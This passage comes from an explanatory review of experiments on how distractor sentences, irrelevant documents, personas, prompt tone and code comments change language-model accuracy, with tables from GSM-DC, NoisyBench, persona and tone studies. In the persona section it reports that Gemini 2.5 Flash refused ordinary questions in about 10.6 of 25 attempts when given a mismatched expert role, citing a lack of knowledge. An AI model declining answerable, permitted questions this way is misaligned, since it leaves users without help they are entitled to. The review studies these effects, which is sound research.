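A tempting clause differs from an ordinary off-topic sentence in meaning as well as in having a number. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested how much the number matters by inserting two kinds of sentence at random places in GSM8K problems. One kind was a factual statement without numbers, taken from a list of 20. The other was a sentence from a different GSM8K problem, and usually contained a number. They added at least one sentence and at most twice as many as the problem already had. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the 13 models.

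| Model | Original | One sentence, no number | One sentence, with number | Twice the problem's length, no numbers | Twice the problem's length, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 74.9 | 72.4 | 60.3 | 54.9 | 36.6 |
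| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 12.0 |

Adding one off-topic sentence that contained a number lowered the accuracy of the nine open models by 6 to 16 points. A sentence without a number lowered it by about a point or less for five of them, although Gemma 2 2B lost 8 points. The four commercial models lost at most about 2 points from one sentence of either kind. The sentences were random, so this test is milder than those in which researchers used search programs to find trivia that causes errors.

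These results are the closest evidence of how models newer than o1-preview would do on NoOp, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4o lost 32 points on NoOp but only 2 here, so the small losses of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do not show that either would ignore a clause that seems relevant. The comparison suggests that an unrelated number lowers a strong model's accuracy only slightly unless the sentence also seems to indicate how to use the number. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, o3's score fell from 88.7% to 80.7% with the most added sentences containing numbers, and to 84.7% with the same number of added sentences without them.

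The two kinds of sentence differed in more than the presence of a number. Sentences from other school problems also introduce new people, pronouns and events, and one of the team's examples from this group, "Jennie is helping at her mom's office", contains no number. Part of the harm may therefore come from the resemblance to a school problem, as in GSM-IC.

Some models also discarded information they needed. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% complete, Windows forces a restart that takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The total is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. After the team added a sentence about someone stuck in traffic, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the traffic as a distraction, but it also dismissed the failed download and the restart as distractions and answered 100.

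### More distractors and longer documents

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled exactly how many distractors each problem contained. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, starts from a diagram in which each quantity depends on earlier ones. A program picks a chain of quantities that leads to the answer and attaches other quantities to it as distractors. If the solution runs from A to B to C, a distractor D might be the sum of all three, which is not needed to find C. The program then turns the diagram into sentences about how many supermarkets various campuses have.

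The team tested six models on problems with two to five steps and up to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each setting. On five-step problems, the share of fully correct solutions from Grok 3 Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15. GPT-4.1's share fell from 26% to 2%. These figures are low partly because a solution is marked wrong if it contains a single wrong equation or uses a quantity before defining it. The problems also use arithmetic modulo 5, in which 4 × 4 equals 1. Accuracy on the final answer alone stayed relatively high.

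Yang and colleagues report that distractors do more harm when the solution is longer. They describe the error rate as roughly proportional to a power of the number of distractors, m:

Error rate ∝ m^δ

The paper estimates Grok's δ at 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The second estimate does not fit the paper's results well. It implies that 15 distractors would multiply the error rate by 3.8, but Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4.

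Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, found no such link with the number of steps. But they had only 56 GSM8K problems per test, which leaves few for each number of steps, so GSM-DC is the better evidence on this point. They compared four kinds of addition across 13 models:

- Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles filled up to 90% of the context window, the most text that a model can process at once. Ten models took this test and lost 56 points on average.
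- A pointless instruction, such as to put the name of a colour before every adjective, cost 8.5 points.
- Background details that did not affect the answer, which the tested model itself wrote into the problem, cost 7.0 points.
- The pointless instruction and the background details together cost 12.9 points.

OpenAI's o1-preview lost little accuracy. On the 56 problems, it made two more errors with the documents (a loss of 3.6 points), one more with the instruction (1.8), two more with the details (3.6) and one more with the combination (1.8). Since the team ran most problems only once, a true loss of several points would fit these results about as well as no loss. But luck can't explain the contrast with GPT-4o, which lost 35 of the 56 problems with the documents.

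The documents made the problems harder in ways other than being irrelevant. The prompt introduced them as context that the model "may find useful", and they came after the question, so the model had to keep track of the question over many pages. About 30% of the replies gave no answer, and Llama 3.1 8B never gave one. Much of the average drop in accuracy may therefore have come from models failing to handle very long prompts rather than from their using the wrong facts.

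### Documents and old chats before the question

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with the kind of material that builds up when a model searches the web or holds a long conversation. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 datasets, which cover questions about retrieved documents; reasoning in mathematics, science and logic; social bias and attitudes to self-preservation; and customer-service tasks that require tools.

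The team tested each question alone and after each of three kinds of added text: random documents, a random old chat, and a "hard negative", which looks relevant but is no use. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives for the mathematics problems, and the team then used a model to check that this text neither changed nor revealed the answer. The table shows AIME25 scores in percent.

| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
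|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 56.0 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 26.7 |

Two problems make up almost seven percentage points on AIME25, so several of these losses could individually be due to chance. But accuracy fell in all 21 cases. On mathematics, text written to mislead usually lowered accuracy no more than random text did, though it lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's accuracy much more.

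The losses were larger on some other tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84% to 33% on one set of questions about retrieved documents, and from 94% to 60.5% on the test of social bias. Giving a model tools and a multi-step workflow raised its scores on clean questions but lowered them on noisy ones, apparently because it relied on the misleading text again at later steps. Noise had one favourable effect, which was that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 49% of disguised harmful requests with random documents in the prompt and 38% without them.

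The study's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, is the relative fall in the harmonic mean of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's 11 scores, from 32.4 to 6.3. A harmonic mean gives most weight to the lowest score, and this model scored 0.8% on one customer-service test. The ordinary average of the same scores falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

Lee and colleagues also found that the more similar a distractor was to the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. Rodionov and colleagues found that adding Shakespeare's plays instead shortened the reasoning. A likely reason for the difference is that models reason about added text only when it might be useful.

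When the team sampled five answers to the same question with a hard negative in the prompt, the longer answers were correct less often. This does not prove that extra reasoning causes mistakes, since a model may write more when it is already having trouble with the problem.

Their attention analysis has a similar limit. It used simple problems with irrelevant statistics added, such as one about a cat and a dog followed by the probability that the cat weighs 325 grams. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered wrongly, its attention to the distractor was much higher than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with the distractor misleading the model, but the team did not block that attention to see whether the answers improved.

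### Training models to ignore distractors

Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 GSM-DC problems, then tested it on new ones. The table shows the percentage of fully correct solutions. "Longer problems" have 16 to 22 steps, more than any in the training data.

| Training problems | Test without distractors | Test with distractors | Longer problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
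| No distractors | 82.0 | 35.9 | 13.2 |
| Few distractors | 67.3 | 64.8 | 6.9 |
| Many distractors | 82.3 | 78.0 | 18.6 |
| A mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.3 |

Training with many distractors almost closed the gap between the first two columns and did not reduce accuracy on clean problems. Training with few distractors made the model less accurate on longer problems than training with none. The team then added a second model that scored partial solutions, so that a search could continue the most promising ones. This raised the best result on longer problems from 18.6% to 24.2%. The training and test problems came from the same generator, however, so the model may have learned to recognise only that generator's distractors.

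In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on example answers usually made their models worse, while reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and receives a reward for correct ones, usually helped. The team also proposed the Rationale-Aware Reward, which adds a second reward when the model quotes or paraphrases the useful passage from the prompt. A judge model compares the quotation or paraphrase with a reference to decide whether it earns this reward.

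Averaged over all 11 datasets, the extra reward gave the best result for every model and every kind of noise. On AIME25, it never added more than 4.5 points to the score from ordinary reinforcement learning, and it sometimes lowered the score. With random documents in the prompt, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 18.7% to 27.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and to 28.8% with the extra reward. With hard negatives, it rose from 14.4% to 27.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning and to 25.5% with the extra reward. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored slightly lower on AIME25 after training with both rewards than before any training, with every kind of noise. The small benefit on mathematics is not surprising, because the extra reward teaches a model to find a helpful passage, and a self-contained mathematics problem has none outside the question. The training also raised scores on clean questions,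 so some of the gain probably reflects a better model overall.

### Does a distracted model fail to reason?

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead reproduce steps they have seen in training. They argue that someone who understands the kiwi problem knows that size has no effect on a count, so a model that subtracts the small kiwis can't have understood it.

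Irrelevant information misleads people, although the argument assumes that it does not mislead a solver who reasons. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which it made children, and even some adults, considerably worse at solving problems. None of the experiments in this section tested people on the same problems, so they do not show whether the models were more distractible than a schoolchild.

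Other results also count against such a strong conclusion. On GSM-IC, Codex nearly always produced at least one correct solution in 20 attempts, which suggests that it could solve these problems, but not reliably. A model with a billion parameters learned to ignore most GSM-DC distractors after training on 30,000 examples, and o1-preview solved 77% of the NoOp problems. The experiments do support the weaker conclusion that these models often chose an operation based on the form of a sentence, without checking what the sentence meant.

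Sun and colleagues offer a different argument for the strong conclusion. When they deleted the final question from GSM8K problems, the models still gave the expected answer 20% to 37% of the time. The team suspects that the models had memorised the problems. That may be true in some cases, but the missing question is often easy to guess. For example, if a problem says that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses seven and she sells the rest for $2 each, a reader will probably guess that the question is how much she earns.

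The tests themselves are also open to objection, because some distractors make the question ambiguous. People who write school problems normally include a number for the pupil to use, and a reader who knows this will look for a way to use every number. One NoOp problem describes a purchase of ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. It asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the buyers intend to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer is $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini answered $39, the difference in cost between the items left after the donation. This is not the most literal reading, but the word "if" suggests that the donation matters.

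Random insertion can change a problem's meaning. In one of Sun and colleagues' problems, Rosie can run 10 miles per hour for 3 hours, and "after that, she runs 5 miles per hour". The question is how far "she" can run in 7 hours, and the answer is 50 miles. The team inserted the sentence about Jennie helping at her mother's office just before "after that". Gemini 2.5 Flash took "she" to be Jennie and answered 35 miles, which is a reasonable reading of the new text. Such a sentence is not irrelevant by the definition used here, because it changes what the question means.

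Defenders of the tests can reply that ambiguity doesn't excuse the clearest failures. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, so no sensible reading of the kiwi problem gives 185. Ambiguity also doesn't explain how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered a problem about a robe that needs three bolts of fibre. Given an added sentence about teachers who have two lessons a day, the model assumed that there were ten teachers, a number not found in the problem, and answered 40 bolts.

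They can also point out that Llama 3 8B did not improve when shown eight solved NoOp examples. If the model had only misunderstood the convention, solutions that ignore the extra clause should have corrected that. Similar examples did help Codex on GSM-IC, though by only about four points. Outside school, people often mention numbers they don't need, so a useful model has to cope with them, if necessary by asking what the person meant.

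The defenders are right that the kiwi and robe problems are clear, but the objectors are right that the loaves and Jennie problems are ambiguous. How many of the NoOp problems are ambiguous is unknown. Giving the problems to people and counting how often they choose the same "wrong" answers as the models would show how much of the loss of accuracy comes from ambiguity.

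## Experiments that tell the model who to be or change the tone

A persona prefix such as "You are a physicist" gives the model a role without changing the problem, whereas a sentence about undersized kiwis can mislead the model about the problem itself. People write such prefixes because they expect better answers, and AI companies have encouraged them. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) note in *Playing Pretend* that Google's developer guide recommends assigning a role and that Anthropic's documentation includes the template "You are an expert AI tax analyst". Experiments suggest that expert roles rarely make answers more accurate, that roles implying ignorance often make them less accurate, and that even a name or a favourite colour can reduce accuracy.

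### When a persona is irrelevant

A persona can be relevant when it clarifies an ambiguous question. For example, holding a heavy box still for an hour takes no work in the physics sense, which requires movement, but it takes work in the everyday sense of effort. Adding "You are a physicist" to the prompt shows which meaning the user intends. The same sentence adds almost nothing to a question that is plainly about physics.

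Other personas are easier to classify. "You are an expert in the ceiling function" is a hint, because it names the concept that the problem needs. "Your name is Gustavo" doesn't help with any mathematics problem, and presumably neither does the Star Trek persona that one automatic search found for arithmetic. A role such as a toddler raises a different difficulty, because a user who tells a model to be four years old may want it to answer as a four-year-old would, even if the answer is wrong.

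### Expert roles on difficult questions

Basil and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested eleven personas on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Eight personas were "world-class" experts in fields from physics to history. The other three were a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who "thinks the moon is made of cheese". They used GPQA Diamond and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry, and ran each question 25 times with each prompt.

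No expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert role. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with all five expert roles reported for it. The engineering role, for example, raised its accuracy by 8.9 points.

Roles that imply little knowledge did more harm. All three such roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Refusals caused some of the harm from mismatched expert roles. When assigned the wrong expertise for a question, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of 25 attempts, usually citing a lack of relevant knowledge.

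The only significant gain on GPQA Diamond came, oddly, from the young child. This persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.029 to 0.164 and a p-value of 0.005. Taken alone, that looks like solid evidence. But 11 personas, six models and two benchmarks allow up to 132 comparisons with the baseline. If no persona had any effect, the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would still flag about seven of the 132 as significant, half of them gains. The chance of at least one result as extreme as the young child's, in either direction, would be

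1 − (1 − 0.005)¹³² ≈ 0.48

This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which they are not, but it shows that one such result is unsurprising. A simple correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.0004. The engineering expert's gain, with a p-value of 0.002, does not meet that threshold either. The agreement among the five gains for Gemini 2.0 Flash is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share a baseline, and a baseline that was low by chance would have produced all five.

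Chance is a less likely explanation for the losses. Basil and colleagues found nine significant losses on MMLU-Pro, where chance alone would produce one or two, and one would expect a model told to answer as a toddler or a layperson to be less accurate.

The study's baseline also had a slight persona, since its system prompt was "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The experiment therefore measures what a role adds to a prompt that already mildly flatters the model. The team also warns that a persona could dramatically improve or worsen results on individual questions, even where the average hardly moved. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with pseudo-words.

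### Names, colours and levels of education

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) sets out three criteria for how a persona should affect accuracy, with a measure for each.

- **Expertise advantage** is accuracy with a suitable expert persona minus accuracy with no persona. It should not be negative.
- **Robustness** is the same difference for the worst of a group of irrelevant personas, such as 12 names. It should be zero.
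- **Fidelity** is the agreement between the order of the scores and the order that the personas imply, for example from primary school to graduate education. It should be positive.

They measure fidelity with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the personas two at a time:

Fidelity = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

If the primary-school, high-school and graduate personas scored 60%, 64% and 62%, two pairs would be in the expected order and one would be reversed, so fidelity would be (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

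The team tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and two other collections. When the prompt told the model to be an expert, accuracy stayed level or rose in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The clearest average gains came from experts that another model had tailored to each question, such as "an expert in Minoan civilization". Those personas also give a hint about the question's topic. Fixed experts, such as "an expert in math" for every GSM8K problem, did not significantly raise average accuracy.

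Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of the tasks, usually for the worse. The largest drop was almost 30 points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

The range from 14% to 59% probably overstates the problem, because the robustness measure keeps only the worst persona in each group. If names had no effect and each of the 12 had a 2.5% chance of showing a significant loss by luck, the worst of them would still show a significant loss in about 26% of tasks. But a separate analysis that used every persona also found significant average losses for names and colours, so the effect is not an artefact of keeping only the worst.

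Fidelity was weaker. Scores rose by 0.7 points with each step up in education, 0.8 with each step in specialisation, and only 0.2 with each step towards the question's field. In most tasks, models scored about the same whether they were told to be an expert in the question's field or in a different one.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried three remedies: telling the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of its answer, having it answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character, and doing both. Across all nine models, these remedies reduced the benefit of expert personas and did not improve robustness. But in the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, they preserved the benefit and shrank the losses from names and colours. Revising an earlier answer also made the scores follow the personas' education and expertise less closely, presumably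 because the model stayed close to its first answer.

### A persona can improve the style and damage the facts

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue that earlier studies disagree because they tested different kinds of task. They say an expert persona helps with what a model learns in post-training, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, but hurts performance on what it learned earlier, such as facts, mathematics and code.

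They tested small models on MMLU, on tests that use harmful requests, and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another model marks out of ten. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, Mistral 7B had to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it added 3 and 6 and found nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one.

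The table compares five models without a persona and with an expert persona matched to each category. MMLU scores and refusal rates for harmful requests are percentages, and the other columns are scores out of ten.

| Model | MMLU | Mathematics | Coding | Extracting information | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 → 69.0 | 8.50 → 8.35 | 7.40 → 6.75 | 6.15 → 6.35 | 60.3 → 67.3 |
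| Mistral 7B | 59.8 → 58.4 | 9.05 → 6.10 | 9.00 → 7.35 | 8.98 → 6.25 | 85.5 → 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 → 46.3 | 7.22 → 7.05 | 8.30 → 7.15 | 5.55 → 7.20 | 52.9 → 62.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 → 50.5 | 6.50 → 6.55 | 5.70 → 6.30 | 7.61 → 6.80 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 → 34.4 | 8.25 → 7.55 | 5.10 → 6.55 | 7.00 → 6.90 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

MMLU scores fell consistently across the five models, and refusals rose consistently among the three that ever refuse. The mathematics and coding scores are much less reliable. Qwen's coding score has a margin of error of about 0.6 without the persona and 1.0 with it, so a drop of 0.65 could be noise. Mistral's results do not fit the proposed division between style and facts, because the expert persona lowered its scores in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and role-play.

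Llama's accuracy on MMLU social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing, so many of its answers were probably in a format that the scoring program could not parse.

The two R1 models, which were trained on a larger model's written reasoning, behaved differently. Almost any persona raised their scores in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the task. Hu and colleagues conclude that these models benefited from the extra text rather than the claimed expertise.

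Their remedy, PRISM, tries to keep the benefits of a persona without the losses. It trains a model on its own output in five steps:

1. The model writes questions that would suit each of 12 personas.
2. It answers every question twice, once with the persona and once without.
3. It judges which answer is better, then judges again with the two in the opposite order. The persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
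4. A small classifier, called a gate, learns to predict from the question whether the persona would win.
5. A set of extra weights, called an adapter, learns to produce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.

For each new question, the gate either switches the adapter on or leaves the original model to answer alone. PRISM raised the average score across all the tests from 71.8 to 73.5 for Qwen, from 79.9 to 81.5 for Mistral and from 67.5 to 70.3 for Llama, with no loss on MMLU. It avoided that loss mainly by leaving MMLU questions to the original model, as Qwen's gate switched the adapter on for only about 6% of them. In the R1 models, the gate left at least 97% of all questions to the original model, so PRISM made little difference. These results do not show that personas can improve recall, and Hu and colleagues tested PRISM only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

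### Rude, flattering and threatening prompts

Tone is a simpler case, because an insult contains no information about the question. In a widely reported experiment, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones, ten times each. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones, such as "Hey gofer, figure this out."

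A four-point gap on 50 questions is a difference of two questions. The significance tests compared the ten runs, so they show that the gap was repeatable on these questions, but not that it would appear on others. The gap was smaller when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the 50-question test in a second paper, *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts, 80.4% with neutral ones and 82.6% with very rude ones.

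They also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions, and added flattery and threats to the tones. Kumar and Dobariya (2026) later tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, but told the models to reason step by step. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the seven tones.

| Model | First study: neutral | First study: flattery | First study: threat | With reasoning: neutral | With reasoning: flattery | With reasoning: threat |
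|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 60.5 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 86.8 | 87.0 |

In the first study, a threat lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points, and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10. Both drops almost disappeared in the study where the models wrote out their reasoning. The prefixes were also worded differently in that study, so the reasoning may not explain the whole change, but written reasoning also removed much of the harm from pseudo-words.

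Other studies have found no consistent effect of politeness. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared three tones in three models. Very rude prompts generally led to lower scores, but the difference was statistically significant only in some humanities subjects.

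Answer length varied far more than accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens per answer after a neutral prefix and 2,195 after a polite one, an increase of 80%. Kumar and Dobariya report this as a 44.3% difference because they divide by the longer average. Since companies charge by the token, the wording of a request can change its price. For the other three models, the gap between the longest and shortest averages was 13% to 23%.

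However, tone may not be the cause. The rude prefix told the model not to "give any extra text", and the polite one asked it to evaluate the question "carefully". These instructions about length and effort would probably change the length of an answer in any tone. Kumar told Fortune that rude and threatening language makes answers shorter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*), but that does not hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its longest answers after a threat, and Flash Lite's answers were 35% longer after the rude prefix than after the neutral one.

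### Prompts that mimic intoxication

In *LLMs on Drugs* (2025), Doudkin told GPT-5-mini in one sentence that it was under the influence of a drug, then gave it 100 school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. Each reply could be at most 300 tokens long and had to end with the letter of the model's answer. The last column, calculated from Doudkin's counts, leaves out replies without a letter.

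| Persona | Correct, of 100 | Replies without a letter | Correct, of replies with a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 45 | 21 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% |

Much of the fall from 45 to 10 correct answers under "alcohol" came from unfinished replies. Doudkin read the replies and found that the reasoning often started well but never reached an answer letter, which the scoring counted as an error. The last column suggests that the alcohol persona also made the completed answers worse, but it rests on only 40 replies, which may not be a fair sample of the questions. The sober score of 45% is suspiciously low for school science, so the token limit or the answer format was probably causing problems even without a drug persona.

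### Why a persona might lower accuracy

Researchers have two main explanations. One is imitation. Models learn from text by writers of every ability, so a model playing a toddler may make a toddler's mistakes even when it could have answered correctly. The other is that staying in character is an extra task, which may draw the model's attention to style and away from the question. Hu and colleagues favour a version of the second, in which a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

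The pattern of losses supports the idea that models imitate the persona they are given. In the Wharton study, personas that implied more ignorance lowered accuracy more, and in *Principled Personas* accuracy rose with the persona's education. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced the effect inside small models. They changed one word in the system prompt, for example changing "good student" to "bad student", and copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. The earliest layers encoded the word's meaning, and attention in the middle layers carried it to the answer. However, negative labels lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.0027 compared with positive ones, or about a quarter of a percentage point.

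Models are also bad at pretending to know less. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), five models playing Norwegian fifth-graders scored between 95.6% and 97.4% on a reading test on which real pupils scored 68.7%. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports that open models playing a character usually used information the character could not have seen or heard, although most commercial models did not.

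*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) went further and asked models outright for mistakes. Its prompts described a pupil who struggles with mathematics and told the models to make realistic errors on 100 GSM8K problems. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 75.0% to 46.3% and GPT-4o from 97.6% to 79.3%, but GPT-4 Turbo lost less than five points. OpenAI's o1 changed its writing style but still got 99% right. In early trials, a single sentence about the pupil's ability had changed nothing. Since even a detailed request for errors has so little effect on some models, imitation is unlikely to be the only reason a one-line persona lowers accuracy, and it doesn't explain why mentioning a favourite colour also lowers it.

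The best evidence that personas draw a model's attention to style comes from *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026). They took requests from real users, wrote each one with and without its persona, and added rules that a program could check, such as a ban on commas. Adding the persona lowered the share of replies that obeyed the rules by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Longer replies did not account for the drop. A judge model still rated most of the models higher for expert depth with the persona. Doudkin's missing letters fit the same pattern.

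But a response can break a rule about commas and still get its facts right. When Ji and colleagues scored whether the content was correct, the effect was positive or negative depending on which model judged it. Style also doesn't easily explain losses on MMLU, where the whole answer can be one letter.

Some of the losses may come from the extra text alone. Three pseudo-words were enough to disturb GPT-5.4's answers, so "Your favorite color is green" may do harm for the same reason. Imitation still better explains the losses with toddler and layperson personas, and attention to style better explains the missing letters and broken rules.

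An experimenter could separate the three explanations by comparing each persona with a string of pseudo-words of the same length, and by varying the persona's ability and style independently. For example, one prompt could describe a professor who speaks in nursery rhymes, and another a layperson who writes plainly. The layperson prompt should reduce accuracy more if models imitate ability, and the professor prompt should reduce it more if style takes up their attention. Models that imitate ability should also make the mistakes that real beginners make, whereas models distracted by style should make scattered errors or leave questions unfinished.

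Researchers may also be able to look for the right answer inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests whether a truthful character's knowledge can still be read from a model's internal activity while the model plays an untruthful character. If the correct answer were readable while a model playing a "toddler" gave a wrong one, the model would have found the answer but not given it, as expected if it were imitating a toddler. If the correct answer never formed, the persona must have disrupted the process of finding it.

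## Experiments on coding tasks

Researchers can confirm that a line added to a program does not change the correct answer by running the program with and without it and comparing the results. In a word problem, they have to judge this by eye. Researchers have added comments, unused functions and decoys to programs and measured how often models then fail. Useless code usually lowers accuracy by a few percentage points and false comments lower it more, but most of the evidence comes from tests in which models read programs rather than write them.

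### What can be irrelevant in a program

Programs contain a lot of text that has no effect on their results. The computer ignores comments, which are notes for human readers. Dead code, such as a function that nothing calls, never runs. A print statement does run, but it only displays a message. Variable names don't affect the result either, but a good name helps a reader, so replacing "price" with "x" removes useful information. The task description can also contain extra prose, as a word problem can.

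Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, checked 14 kinds of alteration by applying each one throughout three large projects and running the projects' 42,971 tests. Every test gave the same result as before. Such a check can't show that added text is harmless to a reader, however, because the computer also skips comments that are false. This made-up function adds up the prices above 10:

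```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > 10:
            result += p   # a comment goes here
    return result
```

Suppose a model has to predict the result for the prices 5, 12 and 20. The function skips 5, adds 12 and 20, and returns 32. The table shows how three comments could affect the model's answer.

| Comment | Kind | Answer from the code | Answer from the comment |
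|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana wrote this file in March." | Irrelevant | 32 | (none) |
| "This line has no effect on the result." | False | 32 | 0 |
| "The function returns 37." | False | 32 | 37 |

None of the three comments affects how the code runs, but only the first is irrelevant in the sense used here, because the other two concern the subject of the question. A model that relied on the second comment would leave the result at its starting value of 0. 37 is a plausible wrong answer because it is the sum of all three prices.

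Researchers do not always distinguish unrelated text from false text. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) has a category called "Unrelated Perturbation Insertion" that includes comments stating that a loop can be removed without changing the output. If the output depends on the loop, such a comment is false rather than unrelated.

### Writing a program and predicting its output

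To test a program written by a model, researchers run it on a set of inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems* (Jo, Engelmann and Choi, 2025) counts a solution as correct only if it passes every test, as is usual. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@10 is the share it solves in at least one of ten attempts. Many different programs can pass, including a faulty one if no test exposes the fault.

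In output prediction, the model receives a program and an input and has to predict the output. Only one answer is correct, and the model has to work through the program step by step, so a single mistake can make the answer wrong. When the model writes a program, it has to choose a method, but the computer carries out the steps.

A model's accuracy at writing programs can differ greatly from its accuracy at predicting their inputs and outputs. In *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broad evaluation of coding models, GPT-4.1 scored 76.8% on the first task and 63.5% on the second, while Qwen3-235B scored 63.2% and 94.1%. Predicting outputs matters less than writing programs in everyday work, because a model with access to a computer can run the program.

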